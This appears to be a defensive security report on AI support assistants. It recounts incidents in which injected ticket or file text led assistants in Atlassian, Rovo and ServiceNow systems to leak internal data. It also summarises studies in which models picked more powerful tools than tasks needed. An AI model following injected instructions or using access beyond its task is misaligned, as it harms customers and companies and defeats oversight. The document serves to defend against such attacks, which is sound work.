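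A developer can follow that advice by working with invented customers, but Maya can't, because she has to answer real ones. Her company therefore shouldn't give her a developer's database connection and try to make it safe. Supabase warns against giving the server to customers or end users, because it runs with a developer's permissions. Supabase lists a separate MCP server for an application's own users, which is closer to what a support desk needs because Supabase planned for it to follow the application's existing row-level rules.

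By mid-2026 Supabase hosted the developer server itself, but the server's safety still depended on its settings. One option makes the server read-only, and another limits it to a single project. Supabase recommends both, and its dashboard fills them in, but the basic address in its installation instructions includes neither. An administrator who copies that address connects an assistant that can write to the database and reach every project in the organisation. The tool for running SQL queries is on by default.

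Read-only mode disables the tools that change anything and runs queries as a database user that can't write. No server option lets an administrator choose individual tables. Supabase had promised finer permissions for access tokens in its September reply, but its later instructions for registering an OAuth client by hand still told administrators to grant write access to every available scope, because the server required all of them. An administrator's company may therefore have a token that can write even if the server using it is in read-only mode.

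Supabase also recommends approving each tool call by hand, but warns that reviewers can tire and that text can be hidden off screen. In the demonstration, a careful developer who had asked only for tickets might have noticed a query for `integration_tokens`.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

The Salesloft Drift attack required no prompt injection. Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, and many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, held the OAuth tokens for those connections. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client notice from the law firm McDermott, Salesloft confirmed that attackers had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

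According to Google's report on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thieves used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to query companies' Salesforce accounts and export large amounts of data, including support cases. They then searched the exports for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google judged that their main purpose was to collect credentials.

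On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Eight days later, Google reported that the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. It advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

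Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were valid, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Limits on what Drift's chatbot could say or do would not have helped, because the thieves used the tokens from their own programs.

### What Cloudflare lost

Cloudflare, which provides security and network services for websites, used Drift to let visitors contact it and Salesforce to handle support. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the thieves first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying how the data was organised. They also looked up the limits on automated requests. On 17 August, they exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it.

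Salesloft revoked the connection three days later, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. The thieves had taken the subject line, contact details and correspondence from each support case, but no attachments. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put credentials in support cases, but some had done so. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious activity connected with the tokens.

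That figure covers only tokens that Cloudflare issued. Customers may also have pasted passwords or keys for other services into support cases. Cloudflare couldn't cancel those, so it urged customers to replace any credential they had shared in a case. Computing's *Cloudflare and Zscaler hit in latest Salesloft Drift supply chain attack* reports that Zscaler, another security company, was also affected.

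Cloudflare also disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, issued new credentials and began replacing them weekly. If the thieves took their tokens by June, weekly replacement would have made those tokens useless by August, but it would have helped less if the thieves could still collect new ones from Salesloft. A stolen token could still work for up to a week, and the export took only three minutes, so the company also needs to limit what a valid token can do.

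A chat agent that opens support cases needs permission to create a case and perhaps to read the one it created, but it has little reason to export all cases. Cloudflare's recommendations include giving each integration only the access it needs, never connecting a vendor through an administrator's account, and accepting a vendor's token only from known network addresses. The address restriction prevents a thief from using a copied token unless they can work from inside the vendor's own systems.

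### A credential broker

A credential broker works like the gateway described for Gmail, but for many services. It holds the keys and tokens, adds the right one to each approved request, and returns only the result to the model. If a company pastes a key into the assistant's instructions instead, the key may end up in conversation histories, logs, stored memories and error messages, and the company would have to find every copy.

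For Maya's request about the double charge, a broker could work like this:

1. The model calls a tool for listing invoices and gives the ticket number. It doesn't supply a web address, a token or a customer identifier.
2. The broker confirms that the session belongs to Maya and that her grant covers ticket 4182. It looks up the customer from the ticket.
3. It obtains a short-lived token for the billing system, for example through the token exchange described earlier.
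4. It attaches the token and sends the request to the billing system's fixed address. If the reply redirects the request to another address, the broker doesn't send the token there.
5. It returns the approved invoice fields to the model, after removing any credentials from error messages and response headers.

The broker's log records the tool, Maya's name and the decision, but never the token itself.

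Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker of this kind made by their own company, Corvic. They ran 16 checks from inside the environment where the agent's code runs. The code made a successful request to GitHub without holding a GitHub key, and the researchers found no key in the program's settings, the request headers it prepared or the file locations they searched. The broker didn't attach the key to requests to three test sites that repeat back whatever they receive, or to two unrelated services.

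All 16 checks had the expected security result, but one connection didn't work because the broker put the key in the request header and the service needed it in the web address. No key leaked, but a support desk should still test each connection before staff depend on it. The study was small, ran only in the vendor's own product, and didn't test what happens when a service redirects a request.

A broker hides the connection's credential from the model, but it doesn't limit what that credential can do. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding the broker, on a scale up to 25. Their score for connections with too much access fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the Supabase demonstration supports them. The leaked keys were in a table, and the assistant could have copied them without seeing the credential that opened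 the database.

The broker is also a tempting target. If Maya's company uses a vendor's broker, a break-in at the vendor can expose every customer's tokens, as it did at Salesloft. Kenney and colleagues cite a similar incident from 2024, in which Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, detected unauthorised access to credentials that users had stored there. If the company runs its own broker, there are fewer tokens to steal, but the company has to secure it. A firm without security staff may be better off with a vendor, provided it can withdraw that vendor's access quickly.

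Short-lived tokens limit the damage only if the thief can't renew them. The Hacker News reports that the Drift attackers stole refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so the broker should keep refresh tokens in a separate, better-protected store and give the programs that call outside services only short-lived tokens. Each of those tokens should cover one service and, where possible, one type of operation.

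A broker also makes keys easier to replace. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes organisations that give all employees the same token, so replacing it requires changing the settings on everyone's computer. With a broker, an administrator can replace it in one place.

### Removing secrets from tickets

Customers will paste credentials into tickets even with a perfect broker. If the customer on ticket 4182 pastes an API key to show that it has stopped working, the company should remove the key before the assistant or a thief can find it.

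The best time to check a message for keys is before the support tool saves it. Once saved, the message may be copied to notification emails, change histories and search indexes, which each have to be cleaned up separately. The check can replace the key with a label such as "[API key removed]", so Maya knows what the customer meant. If a support tool doesn't allow checks before saving, the company can put one in its contact form, but messages sent by email will bypass it.

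Removing a key from a ticket doesn't cancel it. If Maya's company issued the key, the company can cancel the key automatically and send the customer instructions for making a new one. If another service issued the key, only the customer can replace it, so the company should tell the customer promptly.

The server that filters ticket fields for the assistant should check the text for credentials again each time it reads a ticket. This second check covers tickets that arrived before the first check was introduced, and internal notes where a colleague has written down a password. It can also recognise key formats that the company has added since the message arrived. Running the same check on the assistant's drafts can stop a key before it reaches a customer.

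### What secret detection misses

Cloudflare searched the stolen cases by combining three common methods for detecting secrets. The first looks for known patterns. For example, Google advised affected companies to search for "AKIA", which marks the identifiers of long-term Amazon keys. This method finds such keys reliably, but Kenney and colleagues note that it can miss credentials in formats the patterns don't cover.

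A detector can also measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is entropy, in bits per character:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the string made up of character $i$. A 32-character key that uses each of 16 characters twice scores 4 bits. The password "Summer2025" scores about 2.9. A detector that flags everything above 3.5 would catch the key and miss the password. It would also flag many harmless strings, such as the checksums that identify files, because they look as random as keys.

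Searching for words such as "password" or "secret" would find a message that reads "my password is Summer2025", but it would also find messages from customers who have only forgotten their password. It would miss a message that reads "I log in with Summer2025".

Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms because most tickets contain no credentials. A support desk might receive 10,000 tickets a month, 50 of which contain a credential. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 45 real cases and about 100 harmless ones, and miss five. If it removes flagged text automatically, it will sometimes delete an order number that Maya needs. Staff could review each flagged ticket instead, but the credential would stay in the ticket until they did.

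Text searches miss some secrets, such as a password in a screenshot or a key that a customer splits across two messages. An attacker can also get around checks on the assistant's drafts by injecting an instruction to encode a key or put a space after every character, so that it no longer matches any search pattern.

A company can detect its own keys much more reliably than anyone else's. It can start every key it issues with the same unusual prefix, and compare anything that looks like a key with its records of the keys in use. This removes most false alarms and lets the company cancel a real key within seconds. It has to rely on the customer to replace passwords and other companies' keys, including any that the scan didn't find.

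## Atlassian and ServiceNow: when outsiders use a staff member's permissions through the assistant

In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant connected through a database role that was exempt from the access rules. One remedy is to connect the assistant as the staff member using it, so that it can open only what that person can. Atlassian and ServiceNow, two large makers of support software, do this by default. Researchers still found several ways for an outsider to reach a company's internal data through an assistant connected to their products. Most of these worked without bypassing a permission check, but in one, ServiceNow's software wrongly identified the outsider as an employee.

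### A customer's ticket in Jira Service Management

Jira Service Management is Atlassian's support tool. Customers submit tickets through a web portal, and staff handle them in their company's Atlassian site. In May 2025, Atlassian launched an MCP server that connects outside assistants to Jira and to Confluence, its software for shared documents. Willison quotes Atlassian's promise that the server keeps data secure and within the user's permissions.

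A month later, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, tested what happens when the assistant reads a hostile ticket. The researchers, who work for the network security company Cato Networks, submitted a ticket containing an injected instruction, as any customer could. A support engineer then handled it with Claude through Atlassian's server. The assistant followed the instruction, read internal data and wrote it into the ticket, where the customer could see it.

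The customer never connected to the MCP server. Each call ran with the engineer's permissions, which covered both reading the data and writing in the ticket. Atlassian's promise held for each call, but together the calls gave an outsider the company's internal data.

The Cato report also describes a longer attack that the researchers did not carry out. An intruder takes over a business partner's email account and submits a request containing an injected instruction. When a product manager uses the assistant to answer the request, the assistant posts a comment with a link on every open issue. An employee follows the link, and the intruder installs malware on the employee's computer. The demonstration makes the attack plausible up to the posting of the comments, because the assistant again writes only where its user may write. The rest depends on the company's other defences, which the researchers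 didn't test.

They also found many companies' support portals with an ordinary web search. The search shows how easily an outsider can submit a ticket, but not how many of those companies had connected an assistant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes the attacker as "gaining full access", which is too strong because the demonstration reached only data that one support engineer could open.

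Waizel and colleagues recommend a rule that blocks, or at least raises an alert on, remote MCP calls that create, add or edit anything. Cato sells a product that can enforce it. Blocking these calls would have kept the data out of the ticket, but it would also stop an assistant from saving a draft as an internal note. A support desk that wants drafts in its tickets would need an exception for a tool that can write only internal notes.

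In a note to customers about MCP, Atlassian calls the use of outside assistants "a customer-elected action" and acknowledges that models are highly susceptible to unexpected instructions. It recommends giving the assistant as little access as possible, requiring approval before any action that changes data, checking where tools come from, and logging what the assistant does. Atlassian doesn't announce any change to its MCP server in the note. It can't control how another company's assistant behaves, but it decides which tools its own server offers.

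Approval before each change would have given the engineer a chance to notice the copied data. It would not have helped with the next two findings, in which data left the company without any change to a record.

### Rovo: data that leaves in a web address

Rovo is Atlassian's assistant. It works across Jira, Confluence and the code-hosting service Bitbucket, and companies can connect it to more than 50 other platforms, such as Slack and SharePoint. Atlassian says Rovo enforces the existing access controls in all of them. In August 2026, two security companies published separate ways to make Rovo send a user's data to an outsider without bypassing those controls.

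Both methods worked because a website's owner can see the full address of every page a program requests from the site. If Rovo adds the text of a ticket to an address and opens that address, the owner can read the text in the site's log. A tool that opens web pages can therefore send data, even though it may appear only to read.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes an attack through a link. The web address that opened Rovo's chat window could include a prompt, which Rovo accepted. When a signed-in employee clicked a link prepared by an outsider, Rovo treated the outsider's prompt as the employee's request, without warning the employee or asking for confirmation. Labels that separate a user's requests from untrusted documents would not have helped, because the prompt arrived as a user's request.

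The fullest record of Atlassian's handling is on Bugcrowd, a site where companies pay researchers who report flaws. *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, by loacker, describes obtaining a private API key from a Confluence page. The same technique worked on data in Jira, SharePoint and Outlook. Atlassian received the report on 4 November 2025, paid $6,000 for it in January 2026, and fixed the flaw on 8 July 2026, eight months after receiving the report. The fix was made on Atlassian's own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

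In the second attack, described in PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a file that contains a hidden instruction and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, then sends what it finds to the attacker's website without asking for approval. If the user returns to the chat later, they see the suggested ticket updates but no trace of the leak.

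PromptArmor calls this a "zero-click" attack. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the user still has to give Rovo the file and make a request. The distinction matters little for a support desk, because staff handle strangers' files and messages all day. PromptArmor says a support ticket could also carry the instruction, although its published example uses an uploaded file.

The attack worked even with Rovo's web search turned off for the whole organisation. The setting removed the search but left the tool for opening pages, which Rovo could still use to open an address it had composed itself. An administrator who turned off web search could reasonably have assumed that Rovo no longer contacted outside sites. Administrators can test this by asking Rovo to open a page on a test site and then checking that site's log.

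*Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, a post on Atlassian's community forum, answers "No", partly because Rovo filters files before the model receives them. PromptArmor's example contradicts this. The filter may still catch some hidden instructions, but a company shouldn't rely on it to catch them all.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, received a case number and followed up twice. It published on 5 August after hearing nothing more. Three days later, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix. Neither company's report establishes whether the July change to links also affected uploaded documents. Until Atlassian confirms a fix, a support desk should assume this route is open.

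### How far one account reaches

Varonis and PromptArmor obtained only data that the signed-in user could open. But one user's rights can extend across many systems. With an assistant like Rovo, the staff member's rights, R in the earlier formula, become a union:

$$R = R_{\text{Jira}} \cup R_{\text{Confluence}} \cup R_{\text{mail}} \cup R_{\text{files}} \cup \dots$$

If the company sets no narrower grant and no ceiling, the effective permission is all of R. Suppose Maya's company connects Rovo to her mailbox because she sometimes looks up old correspondence. An instruction injected into a billing ticket could then make Rovo access her messages to the personnel department, which were never in the ticket system.

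Varonis therefore advises companies to disconnect integrations they don't use, keep Rovo from accessing legal, personnel and financial material, and turn off browsing agents that staff don't need. A billing desk could start by disconnecting mailboxes and shared drives, since most of its replies need only the ticket and the invoices. Atlassian's *Scale confidently with new AI trust and governance controls* also announces controls in its Guard Premium product to keep confidential data out of Rovo.

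Rovo is on by default in Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. Administrators can block it for individual apps, and Enterprise customers with the newer access settings can also block it for groups of users. But if a site runs several apps from the Jira family, Rovo's search and chat stay available until administrators block Rovo in all of them. If an administrator blocks it only in the support tool, Maya may still be able to use it there.

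Varonis explains the leak with Willison's term "lethal trifecta", which describes an assistant that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The Rule of Two, discussed later, limits such combinations. Varonis adds that an assistant can leak data without direct internet access. In another case it studied, the data left through trusted services and the user's browser.

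### ServiceNow: one agent enlists another

Companies use ServiceNow's software to run IT support and other services. Its AI product, Now Assist, contains agents, each with instructions and tools for one kind of task. An administrator can deploy one agent to sort tickets and another to edit records, which seems like a sensible way to separate reading from writing.

AppOmni, which sells security software for online business applications, found that the default settings undid this separation. Agents in Now Assist can find and use each other through a feature called agent discovery. If one agent can't complete a task, a component called the Orchestrator looks for another that can. Discovery needs a model that supports it, and the agents must be on the same team and marked as discoverable. The default settings met all of these conditions. Agents published to the same chat channel joined the same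 team automatically, often without the administrator realising.

AppOmni tested two of ServiceNow's standard agents in a chat that only an administrator could use. Its researcher created an ordinary account that could submit tickets but not read anyone else's, and used it to submit one containing an injected instruction. When the administrator asked for help with that ticket, the first agent brought in the second, which copied into it text from another ticket that the ordinary user couldn't open. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

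| Agent | Its own tools | Whose rights it used | What the injected text could make it do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket sorter | Read and summarise tickets | The administrator's | Anything either agent could do |
| Record manager | Read, create and update task records | The administrator's | Anything either agent could do |

In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give an account the administrator role and, where the company had set up outgoing mail, to send records out by email.

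Both agents used the administrator's rights, not those of the person who wrote the ticket, because Now Assist normally applies the rights of whoever started the conversation. ServiceNow checked whether the administrator could read one ticket and change the other, and the administrator could do both.

The tools were separate only on paper. Let T(a) be the tools of agent a, and D(a) the set of agents it can enlist, directly or through others. Text that agent a reads can then trigger any tool in

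$$T^{*}(a) = T(a) \cup \bigcup_{b \in D(a)} T(b)$$

An administrator has to examine T*, not just the tool list of the agent that reads the tickets, to find out what an injected instruction could do. If the company puts the two agents in separate teams, D(a) is empty and the sorter can use only its own tools. The company could also keep both agents in one team but give them different rights.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation about it. AppOmni's Aaron Costello also didn't regard it as a fault in the AI. He told The Hacker News (2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

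ServiceNow is right that discovery worked as designed and that administrators can change the settings. But AppOmni reports that most users, and even administrators, don't know that the components behind discovery exist, so few of them can have chosen to let a ticket sorter edit records. Clearer documentation helps people who read it, but a default of separate teams would also have protected people who don't.

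AppOmni also recommends supervised mode, in which a person approves each action, for tools that change records or send email. The company had a commercial interest, since it announced a monitoring product for ServiceNow's agents on 19 November 2025, but neither supervised mode nor separate teams requires that product. Administrators should also check a setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any one of them does.

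### Limiting the rights an agent inherits

ServiceNow says an agent's access list controls who can start the agent, "not what the agent can do during execution". Even if Maya's company lets only the billing team start an agent, a customer can still influence the agent through a ticket that the team asks it to read.

ServiceNow also lets administrators choose the identity an agent runs under. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes a default "dynamic user", which has the rights of whoever starts the agent, and an "AI user", a separate account with its own roles. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that since the Yokohama Patch 6 and Zurich Patch 1 releases, administrators must configure this access before saving an agent.

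Administrators can use role masking to limit agents that run as the dynamic user. ServiceNow's *Permissions-based access control* describes it as a list of the roles that agents may inherit. If an administrator starts an agent but the list contains only a ticket-handling role, the agent should not be able to give anyone the administrator role. It could still copy text from one ticket to another if that role can open both, because role masking doesn't limit the agent to one record as the grant for ticket 4182 does.

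Role masking doesn't apply to AI users. Their roles can also carry over to the next check, because when one component calls another, ServiceNow checks the identity under which the previous component ran. If Maya starts an agent that runs as an AI user with wider roles than hers, she might see records she isn't allowed to open, as with a shared service account. An AI user is therefore a poor choice for a staff chat unless its roles are narrower than those of everyone who can start the agent.

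### BodySnatcher: a shared key and an email address

In October 2025, AppOmni told ServiceNow about a separate flaw, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher. The flaw caused the software to apply a user's permissions to someone else.

ServiceNow lets people use its chatbot from other programs, such as Slack. When a message arrives, ServiceNow checks a secret key to verify that the connection is genuine, then uses a linking rule to match the writer to an employee's ServiceNow account.

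The connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents used the same key at every customer. They also identified senders by email address alone, without a second proof of identity such as a code from an app. Anyone with the key could impersonate any employee whose address they knew. AppOmni considered the impersonation fairly harmless by itself, because the outsider could send messages but couldn't see the replies.

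This was dangerous because one agent that ServiceNow supplied to customers could create records in any table, including those that define accounts and roles. In AppOmni's proof of concept, an outsider posing as an administrator used this agent to create a new administrator account. The tool ran in supervised mode and required confirmation, but ServiceNow accepted that confirmation from the impostor. If Maya approves replies in a chat window, the server has to verify that the approval comes from her.

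AppOmni lists these versions:

| Application | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | 3.15.1 and earlier, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), uses information from ServiceNow and gives 5.0.26 as the first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents. AppOmni's wider range includes 5.0.24 and 5.0.25, so upgrading is the safer choice for a company still running either version.

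On 30 October 2025, a week after the report, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, according to its advisory in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. It gave companies that ran the software themselves updates to install. ServiceNow also replaced the shared key and removed the agent that AppOmni had used. It disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Red Hot Cyber quotes the company as saying it knew of no attacks on customers through the flaw.

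The official record classes BodySnatcher as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", so the identity check was only part of the problem. An agent with fewer permissions would have let the impostor do much less. AppOmni warns that companies can repeat both mistakes in their own connections and agents. It recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever an outside account is linked, reviewing new agents before they go live, and disabling agents that nobody uses, because an attacker could use BodySnatcher to start an active agent even if no administrator had ever deployed it to a chat.

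### What a staff member's permissions guarantee

When an assistant inherits Maya's permissions, an outsider can use it to reach only what she can reach. If the lawyers' note is in a private group that she can't open, no instruction in a ticket can make her assistant fetch it. But this limit holds only if the software has correctly identified Maya. With BodySnatcher, the outsider could choose an administrator's account and get that administrator's permissions.

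Like a valid token, permissions do not establish that Maya wanted the action. A permission check considers the user, the operation and the record. Suppose ticket 3977 belongs to another customer. Maya may ask her assistant to read it because it describes a similar double charge, or an injected instruction in ticket 4182 may make the assistant read it. The support tool receives the same request in both cases:

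$$\text{check}(\text{Maya}, \text{read}, \text{ticket } 3977) = \text{allow}$$

This check receives identical inputs for both requests, so it can't distinguish them, however much it is improved. The software needs more information, such as the task Maya set, the source of the text that led to the call, or her approval of that exact action.

The grant from the first section provides some of this, because under it the assistant can only read ticket 4182 and its account record and save a draft.

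| Action that an injected instruction requests | With all of Maya's permissions | With the grant for ticket 4182 |
|---|---|---|
| Read another customer's ticket | Allowed | Blocked |
| Search Maya's connected mailbox | Allowed | Blocked |
| Post a reply to the customer | Allowed | Blocked |
| Read the internal notes on ticket 4182 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Save a misleading draft on ticket 4182 | Allowed | Allowed |

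This grant would have stopped the copying between tickets that AppOmni demonstrated, because the assistant could not have read the second ticket. It would stop the Rovo leaks only if it also covered the tool for opening web pages. Maya's rights in the support tool don't determine which outside sites her assistant may contact, so the company has to set that limit separately.

Employees can be tricked too. A caller could persuade Maya to read out another customer's details, and the company wouldn't respond by taking away her access to tickets. But Maya would hear the request and could refuse it, whereas the engineer in the Cato demonstration had only asked for help with a ticket. A leak through the assistant may also be hard to find afterwards. Varonis notes that the assistant's actions appear under a legitimate user's identity and blend in with ordinary use.

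The stronger objection is that narrow grants make an assistant less useful. Companies connect Rovo to many systems so it can find things their staff would miss. If Maya's assistant has a grant only for ticket 4182, it can't discover that ticket 3977 had the same cause, so she has to search for it herself or ask for wider access. If that happens several times a day, she or her manager will probably ask for a broad grant and leave it in place.

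## Experiments on narrowing an assistant's permissions

If Maya has to ask for wider access several times a day, narrow permissions won't last long. In 2026, several research groups tested how much less AI agents get done with limited tools. Most of these experiments also measured how much harm the limits prevent. Few of the tasks involve customer support.

### Which tool a model picks by itself

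A company could give its assistant many tools and rely on the model to choose the least powerful one that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 invented scenarios. In each scenario, the model receives a task and six tools that can all complete it, but three of the tools have more authority than the task needs. For a question about the user's calendar, for example, one tool might read only the calendar while another also opens email and files.

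The ordinary tools return temporary errors at first, such as a lost connection. The model has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the model calls a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama-3.1-8B (55.9%), had the highest rates, but Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-v3.2 and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B also exceeded 30%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

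The models chose powerful tools more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35. On a support desk, the equivalent would be an assistant switching to a general database tool because the ticket tool timed out.

Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7% after this training, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models specifically to follow least privilege worked better, bringing Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27% of scenarios.

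In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models in October. They tested an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry before turning to a stronger one, and labels giving each tool's type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The table compares results for the five larger models with no guidance and with both the instruction and the labels.

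| Model | Used a powerful tool | Completed the task | Completed it without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% → 39.3% | 96.0% → 90.4% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% → 57.0% | 92.8% → 87.7% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% → 51.3% | 66.7% → 82.0% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% → 2.4% | 66.9% → 68.2% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% → 3.3% | 19.9% → 23.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

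The rates in the first column are higher than those of Yang and colleagues because they also count calls a model made to powerful tools after trying every ordinary tool once. Those calls were unnecessary too, since each ordinary tool worked on the second attempt. With labels alone, most models used powerful tools later, but not much less often.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only a fifth of the tasks. In most scenarios it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts this as an unfinished task, but Maya might prefer that the assistant stop, because she can try again a minute later.

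An instruction and labels are easy to add, but a model can ignore both. Even with both in place, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39% of scenarios, so a support desk should remove the tools it doesn't want the assistant to use. Privilege budgets, discussed in the next section, would set a binding limit.

### Hiding tools that the task doesn't need

The company can easily tell that an assistant replying to a billing question doesn't need tools for deleting tickets or searching all customers, but it is harder to tell which tools a less familiar task needs. Records of past use can mislead, because agents often call tools they could do without. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead removes a tool in a test environment, runs the task again and checks whether the agent still finishes. One test assistant looked for failed software releases in log files and filed bug reports. It ran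 terminal commands in 31% of runs, so permissions based on past calls would have included the terminal. When the terminal was removed, the assistant read copies of the logs through another tool and still filed the report. Removing the tool for filing reports cut its success rate from 93% to 8%.

The PRISM system uses 512 such trials per benchmark to learn which sets of tools are enough for which tasks. It then groups similar tasks into about seven roles, each with its own tools, and assigns a role based on the task description before the agent reads any outside text.

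Luo and colleagues measure the remaining danger as a "blast radius", the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could reach after injecting an instruction through one tool's output. They first draw links between tools. A link runs from one tool to another if the first returns the type of data that the second requires, or if values from the first often turned up in calls to the second during test runs. The blast radius is then

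$$BR(m,e) = \frac{|\text{Reach}(e,m) \cap H|}{|H|}$$

Here $m$ is the set of granted tools, $e$ is the tool through which the attack enters, and $H$ is the set of all high-risk tools, granted or not. $\text{Reach}(e,m)$ contains every granted tool an attacker can reach from $e$ by following the links. PRISM searches for the grant with the smallest blast radius at the worst entry point.

Suppose a support system has 20 high-risk tools. If an instruction in a ticket could lead the assistant to use any of them, the blast radius is 100%. If the company grants only the tool for saving drafts, the blast radius is 1/20, or 5%. It would also be 5% if the company granted only the tool for sending replies, because the formula counts all high-risk tools equally. A support desk therefore can't use the blast radius to compare the risks of drafting and sending.

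Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks from three benchmarks, with four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. PRISM cut the average number of tools from 45.7 to 9.9 and the blast radius from 100% to 15.9%. The agents completed 78.2% of tasks, compared with 79.4% when they had every tool, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

Another test used 486 attacks from AgentDojo, a test bed that gives agents working tools, ordinary tasks and injected instructions. The agents carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases with every tool available, and in 6.1% with PRISM. Most of the remaining failures came from tasks that required writing something, as a drafting assistant always does.

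Software can also hide a tool for only part of a task. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, rate saving a draft as medium risk and sending an email as high risk. Their software hides the send tool until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. They tested it with seven models on 80 simulated email, file and calendar tasks, each with three versions of an injected instruction. With a simpler filter that showed only the tools needed for the next step, the models made the forbidden call in 25% of trials. With Iyer and Babu's software, they never made it, and every model still completed the tasks that legitimately needed a high-risk action.

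All seven models scored exactly 25% with the simpler filter, mostly because of how the test was designed. That filter exposed the dangerous tool in 20 of the 80 tasks, and where possible the test software forced the model to call one of the few tools it could see. The experiment shows that a model can't call a hidden tool, but it doesn't measure how well any of these models resists an injection.

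In this benchmark, reading an email can be enough to confirm the recipient and reveal the tool. A similar rule on a support desk would give the assistant its send tool as soon as it opened the ticket, before Maya had seen a draft. The company should reveal the tool only after she has approved the exact message.

### Checking the recipient

Hiding tools doesn't prevent misuse of a tool that the task needs. If Maya's assistant is allowed to email the customer, an injected instruction could make it send the same email to someone else. To prevent this, software outside the model has to check each call's arguments, such as the recipient, before the call runs.

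Developers often have to add this check themselves, because the three agent frameworks in Mellafe Zuvic's audit don't run it by default. The audit tested no live services, so it doesn't show how many companies have left the check out.

Progent is a research system for writing such checks. According to Zhou and Zhang, it tests each call and its arguments against a policy, and requires approval before anyone expands that policy. In plain notation, a rule for Maya's assistant might be:

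```text
allow send_reply
  if ticket = 4182
  and recipient = the address on that ticket's account record
refuse every other send_reply call
```

In Luo and colleagues' comparison, Progent lowered the blast radius to 33.8%, with 76.3% of tasks completed, and the agents carried out a high-risk action in 20.5% of the AgentDojo attacks. These results are weak evidence against Progent, because Luo and colleagues were comparing it with their own system and wrote Progent's policies themselves. The blast radius also does not account for argument checks, so a send tool limited to one address counts the same as one that can write to anyone.

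The program that makes the check must also have access to the limit the user set. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. If the system turns that decision into a token that permits sending mail in general, the mail service will also let the agent send the summary to Bob. Microsoft's Mail.Send and Google's gmail.send are such general permissions, so the company's own server has to check the recipient.

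### Tracking where an address came from

Suppose Maya asks the assistant to send a copy of an invoice to the address on the customer's account record, but an attacker has put another address in the ticket. To tell the two addresses apart, the software needs to track where the address in the call came from.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a system that records this. For Maya's request, it would work like this:

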